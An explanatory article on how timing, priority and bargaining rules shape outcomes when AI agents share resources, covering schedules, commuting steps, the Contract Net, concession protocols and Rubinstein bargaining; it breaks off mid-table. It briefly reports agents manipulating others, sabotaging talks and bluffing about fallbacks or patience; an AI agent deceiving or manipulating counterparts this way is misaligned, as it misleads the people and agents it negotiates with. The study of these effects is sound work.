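# Coordination and negotiation among AI agents: how timing and priority change the outcome

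## Agents, shared resources and branching outcomes

Coordination among AI agents is the process by which several programs, each working on a task for a person or organisation, divide up work and shared resources. An agent here is a program that observes, decides and acts towards a goal. In current systems, a large language model usually makes the decisions and acts by calling tools such as a file editor, a booking form or a command line. When several agents share a budget, a calendar or a codebase, the result depends on the agents' goals, but also on whose request arrived first, which requests take precedence, and what each agent had read by the time it acted. The same agents with the same tasks can therefore produce different results on different days, even if none of them makes a mistake.

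The subject draws on bargaining theory from economics and the theory of concurrent systems from computer science. Bargaining theory covers parties who want different things and must agree on a division, and the theory of concurrent systems covers programs that run at the same time on the same data. Database engineers have dealt with concurrency for decades, but their programs typically finish in milliseconds and follow fixed code. An agent may take minutes over a task, and its next step depends on text it has just read.

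### What an agent reads and writes

*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for running several agents in one live environment and describes the structure that most current agents share. Each agent has a private context, a text that holds its instructions, its tool calls, their results and the model's own output. The model works from this text at every step, and new material is added only at the end. Several agents can reach the state outside the context, which includes files, database tables, calendars and running servers. An agent can read or change that state only through tool calls. A read copies a value into the context, and the copy stays the same even if another agent then changes the original. An agent that still relies on the old value is relying on a stale read. A write changes the outside state itself.

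Lyu and colleagues divide writes into two classes. A blind write ignores whatever was there before, so repeating it has no further effect. For example, setting a meeting to three o'clock twice leaves the same calendar as setting it once. Writes in the other class build on the earlier contents, so adding an entry to a list twice leaves two entries. The difference rarely matters to an agent working alone, but when several agents write to the same place, it affects how easily anyone can repair a mistimed write.

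A shared resource is anything that several agents use or change. A protocol is a set of rules that determines who may act or speak and when, what each move means, and when a decision is final. Examples include "first come, first served", a round of offers and counter-offers, and an arrangement in which one program collects every request and decides for all the agents.

Such settings are already in use or under test. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, can run several instances as a team that shares a task list and exchanges messages, though Anthropic warns in *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* that the feature is experimental. Team members do not get separate working copies of the code, so Anthropic advises users to give each one a different set of files. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) had the personal assistants of 4, 8 or 16 users fill one food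 order under a spending cap, so one user's dish limited what the others could have. Lyu and colleagues had two agents work on a live cluster managed with Kubernetes, software that runs programs across many machines. One agent repaired a faulty release while the other prepared a trial version of an affected service.

Two writers that share a resource can easily interfere with each other. The version-control program git keeps an index, a list of the changes that will go into the next saved version, or commit. In *Git Worktrees for Parallel AI Agents*, Mikhalev (2026) had two writers share one index. With a pause of 200 milliseconds, all 333 commits contained the other writer's file. When each writer had a separate working copy, no commit did. This is one engineer's own test, but the mechanism is simple. Both writers add to the same list, and whoever commits first takes everything on it. Similar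 problems occur in multi-agent systems. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) classifies problems that practitioners reported in open-source projects. The largest class, at 22.0 percent, was orchestration and execution, which includes agents or tasks that ran in an unexpected order. The classification also includes parallel agents whose software fails to manage their shared state.

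### Six orders, two outcomes

A small invented example shows how much the order of arrival can change the outcome. Three agents share a server with 10 free units of compute. Agent A needs 6 units for a job worth 9 to its user, B needs 5 for a job worth 8, and C needs 4 for a job worth 6. The server handles requests in order of arrival. It grants a request in full if enough units remain and otherwise rejects it permanently. Agents never return units. The requests total 15 units, so the server must reject at least one.

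A schedule is the order in which the agents' steps take effect. Each of the three agents has one step, its request, so there are 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 possible schedules.

| Order of arrival | First request | Second request | Third request | Jobs that run | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A takes 6, leaving 4 | B does not fit | C takes 4, leaving 0 | A and C | 15 |
| A, C, B | A takes 6, leaving 4 | C takes 4, leaving 0 | B does not fit | A and C | 15 |
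| B, A, C | B takes 5, leaving 5 | A does not fit | C takes 4, leaving 1 | B and C | 14 |
| B, C, A | B takes 5, leaving 5 | C takes 4, leaving 1 | A does not fit | B and C | 14 |
| C, A, B | C takes 4, leaving 6 | A takes 6, leaving 0 | B does not fit | A and C | 15 |
| C, B, A | C takes 4, leaving 6 | B takes 5, leaving 1 | A does not fit | B and C | 14 |

Each row is a branch, one possible course of events from the same starting point. The example has order dependence, since scheduling the same steps differently can change the outcome, but the six branches lead to only two outcomes. The outcome depends on whether A comes before B, and C's place in the queue makes no difference.

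Branches also merge. A tree of all the possibilities has 16 nodes: the start, three after the first request, six after the second and six after the third. But the server's record of who holds units takes only six values, namely nobody, A alone, B alone, C alone, A with C, and B with C. Once A or B has its units, the other can no longer get its own, so the first request settles the outcome unless it comes from C, in which case the second request does.

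On every branch, C gets its units, but A and B never both get theirs, because together they need eleven and the server never hands out more than ten. A condition that holds in every reachable state, such as this ten-unit limit, is called an invariant. An operator could promise C's user a finished job without knowing the schedule, but could not promise A's user anything. The order matters more to A's user, who gets a value of either 9 or zero, than to the group, whose value is either 15 or 14, a loss of about 7 percent.

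### Steps that commute

C's place in the order makes no difference because its request commutes with each of the others, meaning that the two can trade places without changing the result. The exact definition comes from research on checking programs with several threads, which are streams of instructions running at the same time. *Unfolding-based Partial Order Reduction* (2015) defines two steps as commuting in a given state if neither makes the other possible or impossible and, when both are possible, taking them in either order leads to the same state. *Symbolic Partial-Order Execution for Testing Multi-Threaded Programs* (2020) writes the second condition as state(s, aa′) = state(s, a′a), where s is the starting state and a and a′ are the steps. Two steps can count as independent only if they commute in every state the system can reach.

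In the compute example an agent can always ask, even if the server will refuse, so only the equation matters. With ten units free, A and C end up holding all ten whichever asks first. If B has already taken five, the server refuses A and gives C its four in either order. B and C pass the same test. A and B fail it because whichever asks first leaves too little for the other. Taking a lock is a common example of a step that disables another, because no other agent can take the lock while one holds it. Steps like these make deadlock possible, a state in which each agent waits for something that another holds.

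The words "every state" matter, as adding an eleventh unit to the server shows. Any two of the three requests now fit together, so every pair commutes at the start. But once A has taken its 6 units, B and C compete for the remaining 5, and similar contests follow if B or C goes first. The six orders now give three outcomes: A with B (value 17), A with C (15), and B with C (14). The extra unit raises the highest possible value, but C is no longer guaranteed to run. These three outcomes remain possible until the server has fifteen units and can run all three requests.

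Practical systems often use a rougher test that doesn't require knowing the amounts. Lyu and colleagues give each tool call a footprint, the set of objects it reads or writes, and treat two calls as conflicting when one writes to something in the other's footprint. This test is cautious. In the example, it counts all three requests as conflicting with one another because each reads and changes the same balance, even though only the contest between A and B affects who gets compute.

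When the agents are language models, two branches that leave the server in the same state can still diverge later, because the agents have read different things. Suppose the server's reply to each agent includes the remaining balance. A reads that four units are left if it comes before C, and that none are left if it comes after. The server ends in the same state either way, but A's context differs, and the model's next decision may differ too.

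### Counting schedules

Real agents take more than one step each. If two agents take three steps each, and each agent's own steps stay in order, then a schedule is determined by which three of the six places belong to the first agent. That gives 6! / (3! × 3!) = 20 schedules. A third agent with three steps raises the number to 9! / (3! × 3! × 3!) = 1,680, and a fourth raises it to 369,600. For n agents with k steps each, the number of schedules is (nk)! / (k!)ⁿ, which soon becomes too large for a tester to try them all.

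Most differences between these schedules do not affect the outcome. Suppose each agent first reads its own file, then sends its request to the server, then saves a note in its own folder. The reading and saving commute with everything the other agents do. Only the order of the three requests can change the outcome, so the 1,680 schedules fall into six groups, one for each order. Since C's request commutes with the other two, the six groups reduce to two, the same two as before.

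Computer scientists call such groups of schedules Mazurkiewicz traces, and a checking program can save a lot of work by exploring one schedule from each. *Quasi-Optimal Partial Order Reduction* (2018) calls a method "optimal" if it explores every trace exactly once. The saving is greatest when the threads share no variables. *Software Model Checking with Explicit Scheduler and Symbolic Threads* (2012) points out that N such threads still have N! interleavings, and a naive checker would explore them all.

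How far the number shrinks depends on what the agents read. If each agent first looks up the server's balance instead of a private file, that lookup conflicts with every other agent's request, because the balance changes when a request goes through. The agent whose request lands last may have looked at the balance before any of the others' requests, after one or after two. The middle agent has two such possibilities and the first has only one. Since the requests themselves can land in six orders, there are now 6 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 36 groups instead of six. Lyu and colleagues observe that language-model agents read broadly, searching whole repositories and listing everything running on a cluster. Another agent's timing can matter at each of those reads, and the minutes of computation between an agent's reads and its writes leave ample time for others to act.

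### Order, chance and context

Besides the schedule, two runs can differ in the models' outputs, which are partly random, and in the material in the agents' contexts.

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) explains how chance affects a model's choice of words. The model computes a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The software turns the scores into probabilities and then draws one token with a pseudo-random number. If zᵢ is the score of token i, its probability is exp(zᵢ/T) divided by the sum of exp(zⱼ/T) over all tokens j. Raising T, the temperature, spreads the probability more evenly across the tokens. In the paper's example of four tokens with scores 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0, the leading token has a probability of 0.869 at a temperature of 0.5 and 0.453 at a temperature of 2. In a chat, a different draw may change only the phrasing. In an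 agent it can change the action, so that a customer-support agent looks up an order on one run and escalates the case to a human on the next. In the compute example, if A's model wrote 5 where it usually writes 6, A and B would fit together and C could lose its place, as with the eleventh unit.

A tester can measure the effect of chance alone by repeating a run with the same turn order and starting context. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus did this in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) with coding agents that worked alone, so turn order was not a factor. They tested three open-weight models, two scaffolds (the software that surrounds a model and carries out its tool calls) and two temperature settings, and ran each combination ten times on 500 programming tasks, for 60,000 runs in all. The share of tasks solved varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between repeats of the same combination.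 Results still varied at a temperature of zero, where the software always picks the most likely token, partly because the servers that run the models introduce small numerical differences. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens.

Those averages understate how much results can vary on a single task. One of the agents solved 34.4 percent of tasks on a typical attempt. Bjarnason and colleagues estimate that it would solve 52.9 percent at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5 percent all five times. The individual run matters most to anyone who shares a resource with such an agent. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) examines clinical agents that place medical orders. With sampling switched on, identical runs of a Llama model also varied, producing orders with different contents in 28 of the 43 groups of runs that placed any orders. The medication differed in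 five of those groups and the dose in three. In three groups of runs with a Qwen model, the agent placed a referral in four of the five runs and failed in the other because it garbled the format.

To isolate the effect of order, a tester fixes what the agents have seen and what they propose to do, then changes only the sequence in which the proposals take effect. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Action Settlement in LLM Agent Environments*, ran this experiment with six scripted agents that move on a grid. They tested all 720 possible orders of the agents' proposals in eight situations under five rules for carrying them out, for a total of 28,800 trials. One rule carried out proposals one at a time. Under that rule, the 720 orders led to four different sets of final positions in a situation where agents competed for space, and to six in a chain where agents could advance only after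 those ahead had moved. The other four rules processed all proposals together before moving any agent. With priorities held fixed, each of these rules led to a single set of final positions per situation, regardless of order.

Because the agents followed scripts, neither chance nor how they read the situation can explain those results. Scripted runs also can't establish how often language-model agents get into such contests. Chen and colleagues also examined archived runs of real language-model agents and found 150 moves among 5,379 usable proposals, with no two agents validly competing for the same cell. With no conflicts to resolve, all 36,135 attempts to settle those proposals again under the five rules gave the same positions.

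Testing the effect of context requires a third design, which keeps the order and the source of random draws the same and changes one thing that an agent has read. Hydari and Iqbal recommend freezing or replaying everything that goes into the context, including retrieved documents, memory and the list of available tools, as well as the tools' answers. A tester can then alter a single item. Testers often can't fix the random draws when they use a commercial model service, so in practice they run both versions many times and compare the averages.

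Paliskara and colleagues came close to such a test with a simulated clinic, in which each patient's agent tried to secure an urgent appointment. In half of the scenarios the patient gave all the relevant facts in one call, and in the other half the facts arrived over two to five calls. Teams built on the model GPT-5.6-sol succeeded in 92.8 percent of cases when the facts came together and 56.9 percent when they were scattered. A single agent that handled all the callers, and so had every fact in one context, fell only from 96.8 to 92.6 percent. Scattered facts also arrive later, so delay could explain part of the teams' drop. But the single agent faced the same delays and did only slightly worse, which suggests that much of the damage came from agents acting without all the facts or failing to use what others knew.

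In a working system the three influences affect one another. A longer piece of sampled reasoning delays an agent's request and so changes the order of requests. An agent whose request comes later reads a different balance, which changes the probabilities from which the model draws its next words. A difference between two ordinary runs of a team is therefore weak evidence about which influence caused it.

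### Order dependence and path dependence

Order dependence means that the outcome of a given set of steps depends on their order. It resembles path dependence, a term from economics and political science for cases in which an early accident shapes results long afterwards. The usual illustration is the QWERTY keyboard, which became hard to replace once typists had learned it and textbooks taught it. Page (2005), in *An Essay on The Existence and Causes of Path Dependence*, argues that everyday use of the term conflates separate questions. One is whether the order of past events matters or only which events occurred. Another is whether the past affects only the next outcome or also the long-run pattern. Page observes that history can affect every outcome along the way without affecting the long-run pattern.

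The compute example can illustrate this if the ten units become free again each evening and the agents arrive in random order. The order decides each night's result, but over a year A and B each run on about half of the nights and the average value is close to 14.5, whatever happened on the first evening. If the server instead deals first with the agents that ran the night before, the arrival order on the first evening permanently decides whether A or B runs. If A arrives before B that evening, A and C go first on every later one and B never runs. If B arrives before A, A never runs.

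Early events can have a lasting effect even when their order does not matter. Page's example is the Pólya process, in which someone draws a ball from an urn containing balls of two colours and puts it back with another of the same colour. Early draws permanently shift the odds, which depend only on how many balls of each colour are in the urn, not the order of the draws. Page calls this "phat" dependence, an anagram of "path". He also argues that any constraint, including a budget or a shortage of space or time, can produce path dependence, because one choice then excludes others. He disputes the common view that path dependence comes from increasing returns, the tendency of a choice to become more attractive the more often people make it.

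The distinction affects how an operator should test a shared system. With random arrivals every night, a long enough record of one server shows both outcomes and how often each occurs. Under the rule that favours the previous night's winners, a year of records from that server would show only A running, and the operator would have to start the system afresh many times to find out that B could have had the place.

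## How agents negotiate over tasks and resources

In the compute example, if B's request reached the server before A's, A's more valuable job did not run. A could do nothing about it, even if its user would gladly have paid B's user to give way. Negotiation lets agents with their own aims make such deals by exchanging proposals until all of them accept one or the talks fail. Alrayes (2015), in *A Concurrent Bilateral Negotiation Model for Open E-Markets*, adds that the parties have some interests in common and others in conflict.

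Negotiation differs from other ways of deciding because everyone must accept the outcome. A vote can bind an agent that voted against the result. In an auction, a rule fixed in advance determines the winner and price from the bids, and a bidder cannot reply with different terms. An order from a superior takes effect whether or not the recipient agrees. Researchers differ on what counts as negotiation. Endriss (2006), in *Monotonic Concession Protocols for Multilateral Negotiation*, counts auctions as a highly structured form of it. Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1996), in *Mechanism design for automated negotiation, and its application to task oriented domains*, observe that AI researchers had used the word "negotiation" for almost any communication that helps agents coordinate.

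Zlotkin and Rosenschein also distinguish systems by who designed the agents. If one organisation builds them all, it can program each to do whatever is best for the group. Agents from different designers follow a rule only if it serves their own side, so the rules have to make cooperation worthwhile.

### Disagreement and efficiency

The disagreement outcome is what each agent gets if the talks fail, and no agent has a reason to accept less. An outcome is Pareto efficient if no alternative would make one agent better off without making another worse off. When B and C run on the ten-unit server, A's user gets nothing. This outcome is still Pareto efficient as long as users cannot pay one another, because B's user would lose a job worth 8 if A ran.

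Payments change this. B holds five units, C holds four and one is free, so B's five and the free one are just enough for A. If A's user pays B's user 8.5 for the five units, A's user gains 0.5 and B's user ends up with 8.5 instead of 8. With such deals, A and C run in all six orders of arrival, and the total value is always 15. But the order still determines who profits. If A arrives first, its user keeps the full 9, since B's user would never pay enough for A's units. If B arrives first, its user gets between 8 and 9, and A's user gets at most 1. The order of arrival sets the disagreement outcome, which is what each user gets without a deal, and any deal has to improve on that.

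Agents that deal only in pairs can miss an efficient outcome. Endriss describes three agents in a circle, each holding its second choice of three items. Each agent's left-hand neighbour holds its favourite, and its right-hand neighbour holds its least preferred item. Any swap between two agents would give one its favourite and the other its worst item, so the agent left worse off would refuse. A three-way exchange would give all three their favourites.

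### The Contract Net

*The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) describes a way to distribute tasks among processors, or nodes, that share no memory and have no central controller. The node that gives out a task is its manager, and the node that carries it out is its contractor. Any node can take either role, and often takes both at once for different tasks. Smith's main example is a network of sensors and processors that maps vehicle traffic.

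The manager first broadcasts an announcement with a short description of the task, the conditions a bidder must meet, the information a bid must include and a deadline for bids. In the traffic example, a node that can process signals but has no sensors looks for sensor nodes in its area and requests their positions and equipment.

Eligible nodes rank the announcement against others they have received, and an idle node may then bid. The sensor nodes prefer the nearest manager. Each one waits until just before that manager's deadline to bid, in case a closer manager announces a task.

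The manager ranks bids as they arrive and sends an award to the bidder or bidders it chooses. It can make the award as soon as it receives a satisfactory bid, or wait until the deadline and take the best. If no acceptable bid arrives, it can announce the task again. A chosen contractor does the work and sends a report, either at the end or in instalments. It may also split the task and announce the parts, which makes it a manager too.

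Smith calls this negotiation because information flows both ways, each side judges that information from its own perspective, and both sides take part in the selection. But the process is closer to a call for tenders than to haggling, since nobody makes counter-offers and Smith's nodes do not work for users with conflicting aims. The manager can also skip the bidding and send an award straight to a node it considers suitable. This resembles an order, except that the node can refuse and give a reason.

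The manager can choose when to award a task. Accepting the first satisfactory bid shortens the average negotiation, but the order in which messages arrive may then change which node gets the task. Smith considers a late bid fairly harmless because at worst the manager picks a less suitable contractor.

### The eager-bidder problem

Bids in the Contract Net are binding, and a node may have several outstanding, so it can win more tasks than it can handle at once. Smith's nodes queue extra awards in order of arrival, so an urgent task may wait behind a trivial one. To limit the problem, only idle nodes bid, and they submit at most one bid at each opportunity. Smith considered letting nodes refuse awards, but this would add at least one message to every transaction. Allowing only one outstanding bid would leave nodes idle while they waited to learn whether they had won.

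A queue does not help if tasks have to run at the same time. Suppose agent D has 10 free units of compute and two managers announce tasks X and Y, each of which needs 6. If D bids on both and wins both, it needs 12 units and must break one promise. If D reserves 6 units for X when it bids, it has only 4 left and cannot bid on Y, even though Y may be the better task and D may not win X. Schillo, Fischer and Kray named this dilemma in *The eager bidder problem* (2001). They compared several strategies and concluded that none is best in every setting.

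Reserving capacity with every bid is safe for the bidder but can waste much of the group's capacity. *The Contract-Net with Confirmation Protocol* (Schillo, Fischer and Knabe, 2001) considers 100 managers with one task each and 100 agents that can each do one task. Every agent bids on a single task, and a manager that receives several bids picks one at random. If the agents choose their tasks at random, a given task receives no bid with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. On average, about 37 tasks go unassigned and 37 agents stay idle.

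Bidding on everything avoids this waste but makes the allocation depend on which manager awards first. Suppose a second agent, E, also has room for only one task. D asks a price of 4 for either task, while E asks 5 for X and 9 for Y. Both agents bid on both tasks and refuse further awards once they are full.

| First manager to award | Who gets X | Who gets Y | Total price |
|---|---|---|---|
| X's manager | D, for 4 | E, for 9 | 13 |
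| Y's manager | E, for 5 | D, for 4 | 9 |

D made the lowest bid for both tasks, so whichever manager acts first takes D. Each manager makes a sensible choice given the bids it receives. But only X's manager has a good alternative, E, and it cannot tell from its bids that Y's manager lacks one.

### Expiring bids and withdrawal penalties

Schillo, Fischer and Knabe propose a version of the protocol in which a bid does not bind the agent. The manager sorts the bids and asks the best bidder whether it can still do the task. The agent commits only when it agrees. If it refuses or fails to answer in time, the manager asks the next bidder. This adds two messages to the negotiation at best, and 2n messages at worst, when all n bidders refuse. Confirmation prevents D from promising 12 units when it has 10, but the outcome still depends on the order of requests because D agrees to whichever manager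 asks first.

Another remedy is to let bids expire. If D's bid on X expires at noon, D can reserve 6 units until then and afterwards use them to bid on Y, provided Y is still open. Similarly, in Smith's protocol, an idle node in a busy network can advertise itself and set a deadline for receiving an award. A short deadline frees capacity sooner but gives managers less time to compare offers, so the best bid may expire before a slow manager accepts it. In Alrayes's work, agents can negotiate with several partners at once and have explicit moves to reserve an offer, cancel a reservation or leave the talks.

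A withdrawal penalty lets an agent leave a contract by paying the other party. In the earlier case, X's manager has already hired D for 4, and Y's manager would have to pay E 9. Y's manager instead offers D 7. If the prices D and E ask equal their costs, D gains 1 by withdrawing from X, even after paying a penalty of 2. X's manager then hires E for 5, but the penalty it receives reduces its net cost to 3, compared with 4 under the original contract. Y's manager saves 2. The tasks now cost 9 in total, as they would have if Y's manager had acted first.

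If the penalty for withdrawing is below 1, X's manager would lose from D's departure. If it is above 5, Y's manager could not offer enough to make the move worthwhile, and the expensive allocation would remain. When withdrawal is free, a selfish agent has an incentive to bid on everything and keep only the most profitable tasks.

In *Automated Negotiation for Complex Multi-Agent Resource Allocation*, An (2010) simulated buyers and sellers of cloud computing who negotiated the price together with the penalty for breaking the agreement. The total benefit to all parties was higher than with fixed prices or with combinatorial auctions, in which buyers bid on bundles of resources. An designed the agents' strategies for this purpose, so the result may not carry over to agents that reason less carefully about penalties. For example, a language-model agent can't weigh the penalty for breaking a promise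 that is no longer in its context.

### Concession by rule

The Contract Net allocates whole tasks. When two agents divide a single resource, they need a way to decide who concedes. Endriss describes one, the monotonic concession protocol, following an earlier account by Rosenschein and Zlotkin. Both agents propose a division at the same time, rather than taking turns as they would under alternating offers. In every later round, each agent either proposes something better for the other or repeats its last proposal. The talks succeed once one agent offers the other at least as much as the other is demanding. If both meet this condition, a coin toss picks one of the two proposals. If both repeat themselves in the same round, the talks fail and each gets the disagreement outcome, which has a value of zero. The number of possible deals is finite, so the talks always end.

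These rules leave open who should concede. The economist Frederik Zeuthen proposed comparing how much risk of failure each agent can bear. Let uᵢ(xᵢ) be the value to agent i of its own proposal and uᵢ(xⱼ) the value to it of the other agent's. The risk limit of agent i is

Zᵢ = (uᵢ(xᵢ) − uᵢ(xⱼ)) / uᵢ(xᵢ).

The agent with the lower limit concedes, and if the limits are equal, both do. A concession should be large enough that the other agent has to concede in the next round.

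Suppose two agents divide 10 units and value each unit equally. Agent 1 demands 8 and agent 2 demands 7, so accepting the other's demand would leave agent 1 with 3 units and agent 2 with 2. If agent 1 accepts, it gets 3 units for certain. If it insists, it gets 8 or nothing. Insisting is worthwhile only if the chance of failure is below (8 − 3)/8 = 0.625, since a 37.5 percent chance of 8 units is worth exactly 3. The same calculation gives agent 2 a limit of (7 − 2)/7 ≈ 0.714. Agent 1 concedes because its limit is lower.

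| Round | Agent 1 demands | Agent 2 demands | Agent 1's risk limit | Agent 2's risk limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 7 | 0.625 | 0.714 | Agent 1 concedes |
| 2 | 7 | 7 | 0.571 | 0.571 | Both concede |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 0.333 | 0.333 | Both concede |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | Agreement |

If the agents can only move in whole units, dropping to 7 is enough in the first round because it makes the limits equal, so agent 2 has to drop as well. By the same reasoning, both agents then drop one unit at a time until they reach 5.

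Endriss notes that Zeuthen's rule amounts to comparing products. Agent 1's opening proposal gives the two agents 8 and 2 units, a product of 16, while agent 2's gives them 3 and 7, a product of 21. The agent whose proposal has the lower product concedes, and the final agreement has the highest product available, here 5 × 5 = 25, which also makes it Pareto efficient. In this example, any opening demands of at least 5 units lead to the same equal split. When agents follow the rule, the outcome therefore doesn't depend on the order in which they speak or the size of their opening demands.

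The disagreement outcome still affects the result. If agent 1 can get 4 units elsewhere, only what it receives above 4 counts as a gain, and the product of the two agents' gains is highest when agent 1 gets 7 units and agent 2 gets 3. More generally, Florijn, Yolum and Baarslag (2024) note in *A Negotiator's Backup Plan* that an agent with a good fallback loses less when talks fail, so it can take more risk and aim for a better deal.

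The rule relies on each agent knowing what the other's options are worth. Endriss (2006) points out in the lecture slides *Bilateral Negotiation* that an agent needs this knowledge even to make a concession, because a concession is by definition an improvement for the other side. If agent 1 falsely claimed to have a fallback and agent 2 believed it, the claim would work just as well as a real fallback. Whether lying helps depends on the type of task and deal. Zlotkin and Rosenschein prove that in one class of task-sharing problems, no lie can help if a lottery gives all the tasks to one agent or the other. In a broader class, an agent can often gain by inventing an extra task.

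Even with full knowledge, an agent may gain by breaking the rule at the last step. Suppose two agents are dividing 11 units and each demands 6. If both concede a unit, a coin toss decides who gets 6 and who gets 5, for an average of 5.5. An agent that stands firm while the other concedes gets 6 for certain, but if both stand firm, they get nothing. In the stable mixed strategy, each agent stands firm with probability 1/11, so the talks fail once in 121 times on average. The agents can avoid this risk with what Rosenschein and Zlotkin call the one-step protocol. Each agent submits one proposal, and they adopt the one with the higher product of their utilities, using a coin toss to break ties. This protocol is stable and efficient, but it also requires the agents to know each other's utilities.

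With three or more agents, it is unclear what counts as a concession, because a new proposal can be better for one opponent and worse for another. Endriss analyses seven definitions, six of which guarantee that the talks end. The other counts any proposal that improves things for at least one opponent, so an agent can alternate between two proposals forever, making a valid concession each time.

### Negotiation in free text

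Agents built on language models can bargain in ordinary sentences. Researchers measure how well they do it with scorable games, in which the researchers know how many points each possible deal is worth to each party. *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2023) adapts one from an exercise for teaching negotiation. Six parties must settle five issues, including funding, for a project such as an airport. Each party has a secret score for every option and a minimum total that it can accept. A deal passes if it meets the minimums of at least five parties, including the project's proposer and the party that funds it. Only about 55 of the 720 possible deals pass.

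The proposer opens with its ideal deal. The agents then take a total of 24 turns over four rounds, in a random order each round, and see only the six most recent messages. The proposer then offers a final deal, which software checks against the secret scores.

With the best set of instructions, GPT-4 reached a passing deal in 81 percent of games and satisfied all six parties in 33 percent. When Abdelnabi and colleagues removed the instruction to work out what the others wanted, these figures fell to 60 and 15 percent. The weaker GPT-3.5 proposed deals below its own minimum in 19 to 27 percent of cases, depending on the instructions. Newer models have long since replaced both, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest. However, the clinic experiment by Paliskara and colleagues suggests that agents still have difficulty combining what each of them knows.

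Under the best instructions, the GPT-4 proposer suggested a passing deal at some point in every game, yet about a fifth of the games ended with a final deal that failed. This result reflects the protocol as much as the model, because no party could formally accept an earlier proposal and close the talks. Under monotonic concession, talks end as soon as an offer meets the other side's demand, so the agents cannot abandon an agreement they have reached.

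Free text lets agents find deals that a fixed format would exclude. On the ten-unit server, A needs 6 units and B needs 5. If they can only send each other a number of units, one of them has to get less than it needs. In free text, A could offer to run more slowly on 5 units if B pays for the delay, or B could agree to wait until the evening in return for priority the next day.

The drawback of free text is that software can't easily tell what the agents have agreed. If A writes that five units should probably be enough, B may treat this as a promise while A regards it as an estimate. A numerical bid with an expiry time is less likely to be misunderstood, and software can reject a bid that exceeds the agent's free capacity or falls below its user's minimum. Free text is harder to check. Abdelnabi and colleagues told their agents not to reveal their scores and needed another language model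 to judge whether they had complied. Free text also gives agents more ways to pressure one another. In the same games, a greedy agent could lead the others to favour its demands, and an agent told to sabotage the talks could build a coalition against one party.

Designers can combine fixed formats with free text. Smith's messages had fixed fields in a common language, but any message could also carry private text after a special character. Abdelnabi and colleagues had their models put each deal between markers so that software could extract and score it. On a shared server, agents could likewise discuss options freely, but only a completed form with an amount, a price and an expiry time would count as an offer. Software could then check A's 5 units against the server's balance, though B might still rely on something A wrote outside the form.

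## Delay, deadlines and the first offer

An expiry time on an offer puts pressure on whoever loses more by waiting. If A's job loses value with every hour of delay while B's can run at any time this week, B can hold out for a better price than A offers. Economists measure the loss from waiting with a discount factor, the fraction of its value that a deal keeps when it is delayed by one round. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 values 10 units in the next round as much as 9 units now, so a higher factor means a more patient agent.

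### Alternating offers

*Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982) shows how the value lost to delay can alone determine a division. Two agents divide one unit of something, such as an hour of server time. Agent 1 proposes a split. Agent 2 either accepts or makes its own proposal a round later, and they keep alternating until one accepts. Each round of delay multiplies the value of agent 1's share by d₁ and that of agent 2's share by d₂.

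Let x be the share that agent 1 keeps when it proposes, and y the share that agent 2 keeps when it proposes. If agent 2 refuses agent 1's offer, it gets y a round later, which is worth d₂y now. Agent 1 has to offer that much and has no reason to offer more, so 1 − x = d₂y. The same reasoning with the roles reversed gives 1 − y = d₁x. Substituting y = 1 − d₁x into the first equation gives

x = (1 − d₂) / (1 − d₁d₂).

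| Proposer's discount factor | Responder's discount factor | Calculation | Proposer's share | Responder's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 / 0.19 | 0.526 | 0.474 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.75 | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 / 0.28 | 0.714 | 0.286 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 / 0.28 | 0.357 | 0.643 |

This derivation assumes that an agent expects the same share each time its turn comes. Rubinstein proved that no other outcome is possible if neither agent believes threats that the other would not want to carry out. Shaked and Sutton (1984) later gave a shorter proof in *Involuntary Unemployment as a Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*. Let M be the most that agent 1 could ever get as proposer. Agent 2 never has to offer agent 1 more than d₁M, so it can count on at least 1 − d₁M when its own turn comes. It therefore refuses anything worth less than d₂(1 − d₁M) now, so M is at most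 1 − d₂(1 − d₁M). Rearranging this inequality shows that M is at most the x in the formula. The same steps, applied to the least that agent 1 could get as proposer, show that this minimum is at least x.

The agents' shares depend on what each would lose by waiting, even though they agree in the first round. The proposer has an advantage because the responder must wait a round to counter. In the last two rows of the table, the more patient agent gets 0.714 if it makes the first offer and 0.643 if the other agent does. This difference shrinks as rounds get shorter, because less value is lost between them. The more patient agent's share approaches ln 0.8 / (ln 0.9 + ln 0.8), or about 0.679, whoever opens. Programs can exchange offers in seconds, so in theory it should hardly matter which one makes the first offer.

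### What the formula assumes

Rubinstein's agents know what a deal is worth to each side. If a seller doesn't know how much a buyer stands to gain, a buyer with a lot to gain has a reason to act as if it had little. Refusing an offer is a credible way for a buyer to show that it has little to gain, because such a buyer loses less by waiting. Rational agents may then take several rounds to agree, and some worthwhile deals can fail.

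Each agent must also know how patient the other is, and know that the other knows this. Suppose agent 1's factor is 0.9 and agent 2's is 0.8. Agent 2 would normally get 0.286 as responder, but if it convinced agent 1 that its factor was also 0.9, it would get 0.474. Agent 1 has little reason to believe a mere claim of patience, so agent 2 has to prove it by refusing offers, which causes the delay that the formula rules out.

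The formula also fails when neither agent loses anything by waiting. Both discount factors are then 1, so it becomes 0/0, and Rubinstein's reasoning no longer leads to a single division.

### The last proposer

The talks must also have no final round. Suppose both agents have a factor of 0.9 and the talks end after n rounds if there is no deal. In the last round, the responder can only choose between the offer and nothing, so the proposer keeps practically everything. One round earlier, the other agent has to offer 0.9 to prevent a refusal and keeps only 0.1. Working backwards in this way shows that the opening proposer's share is (1 − (−0.9)ⁿ) / 1.9.

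| Rounds allowed | Who proposes last | Opening proposer's share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opening proposer | 1.000 |
| 2 | Other agent | 0.100 |
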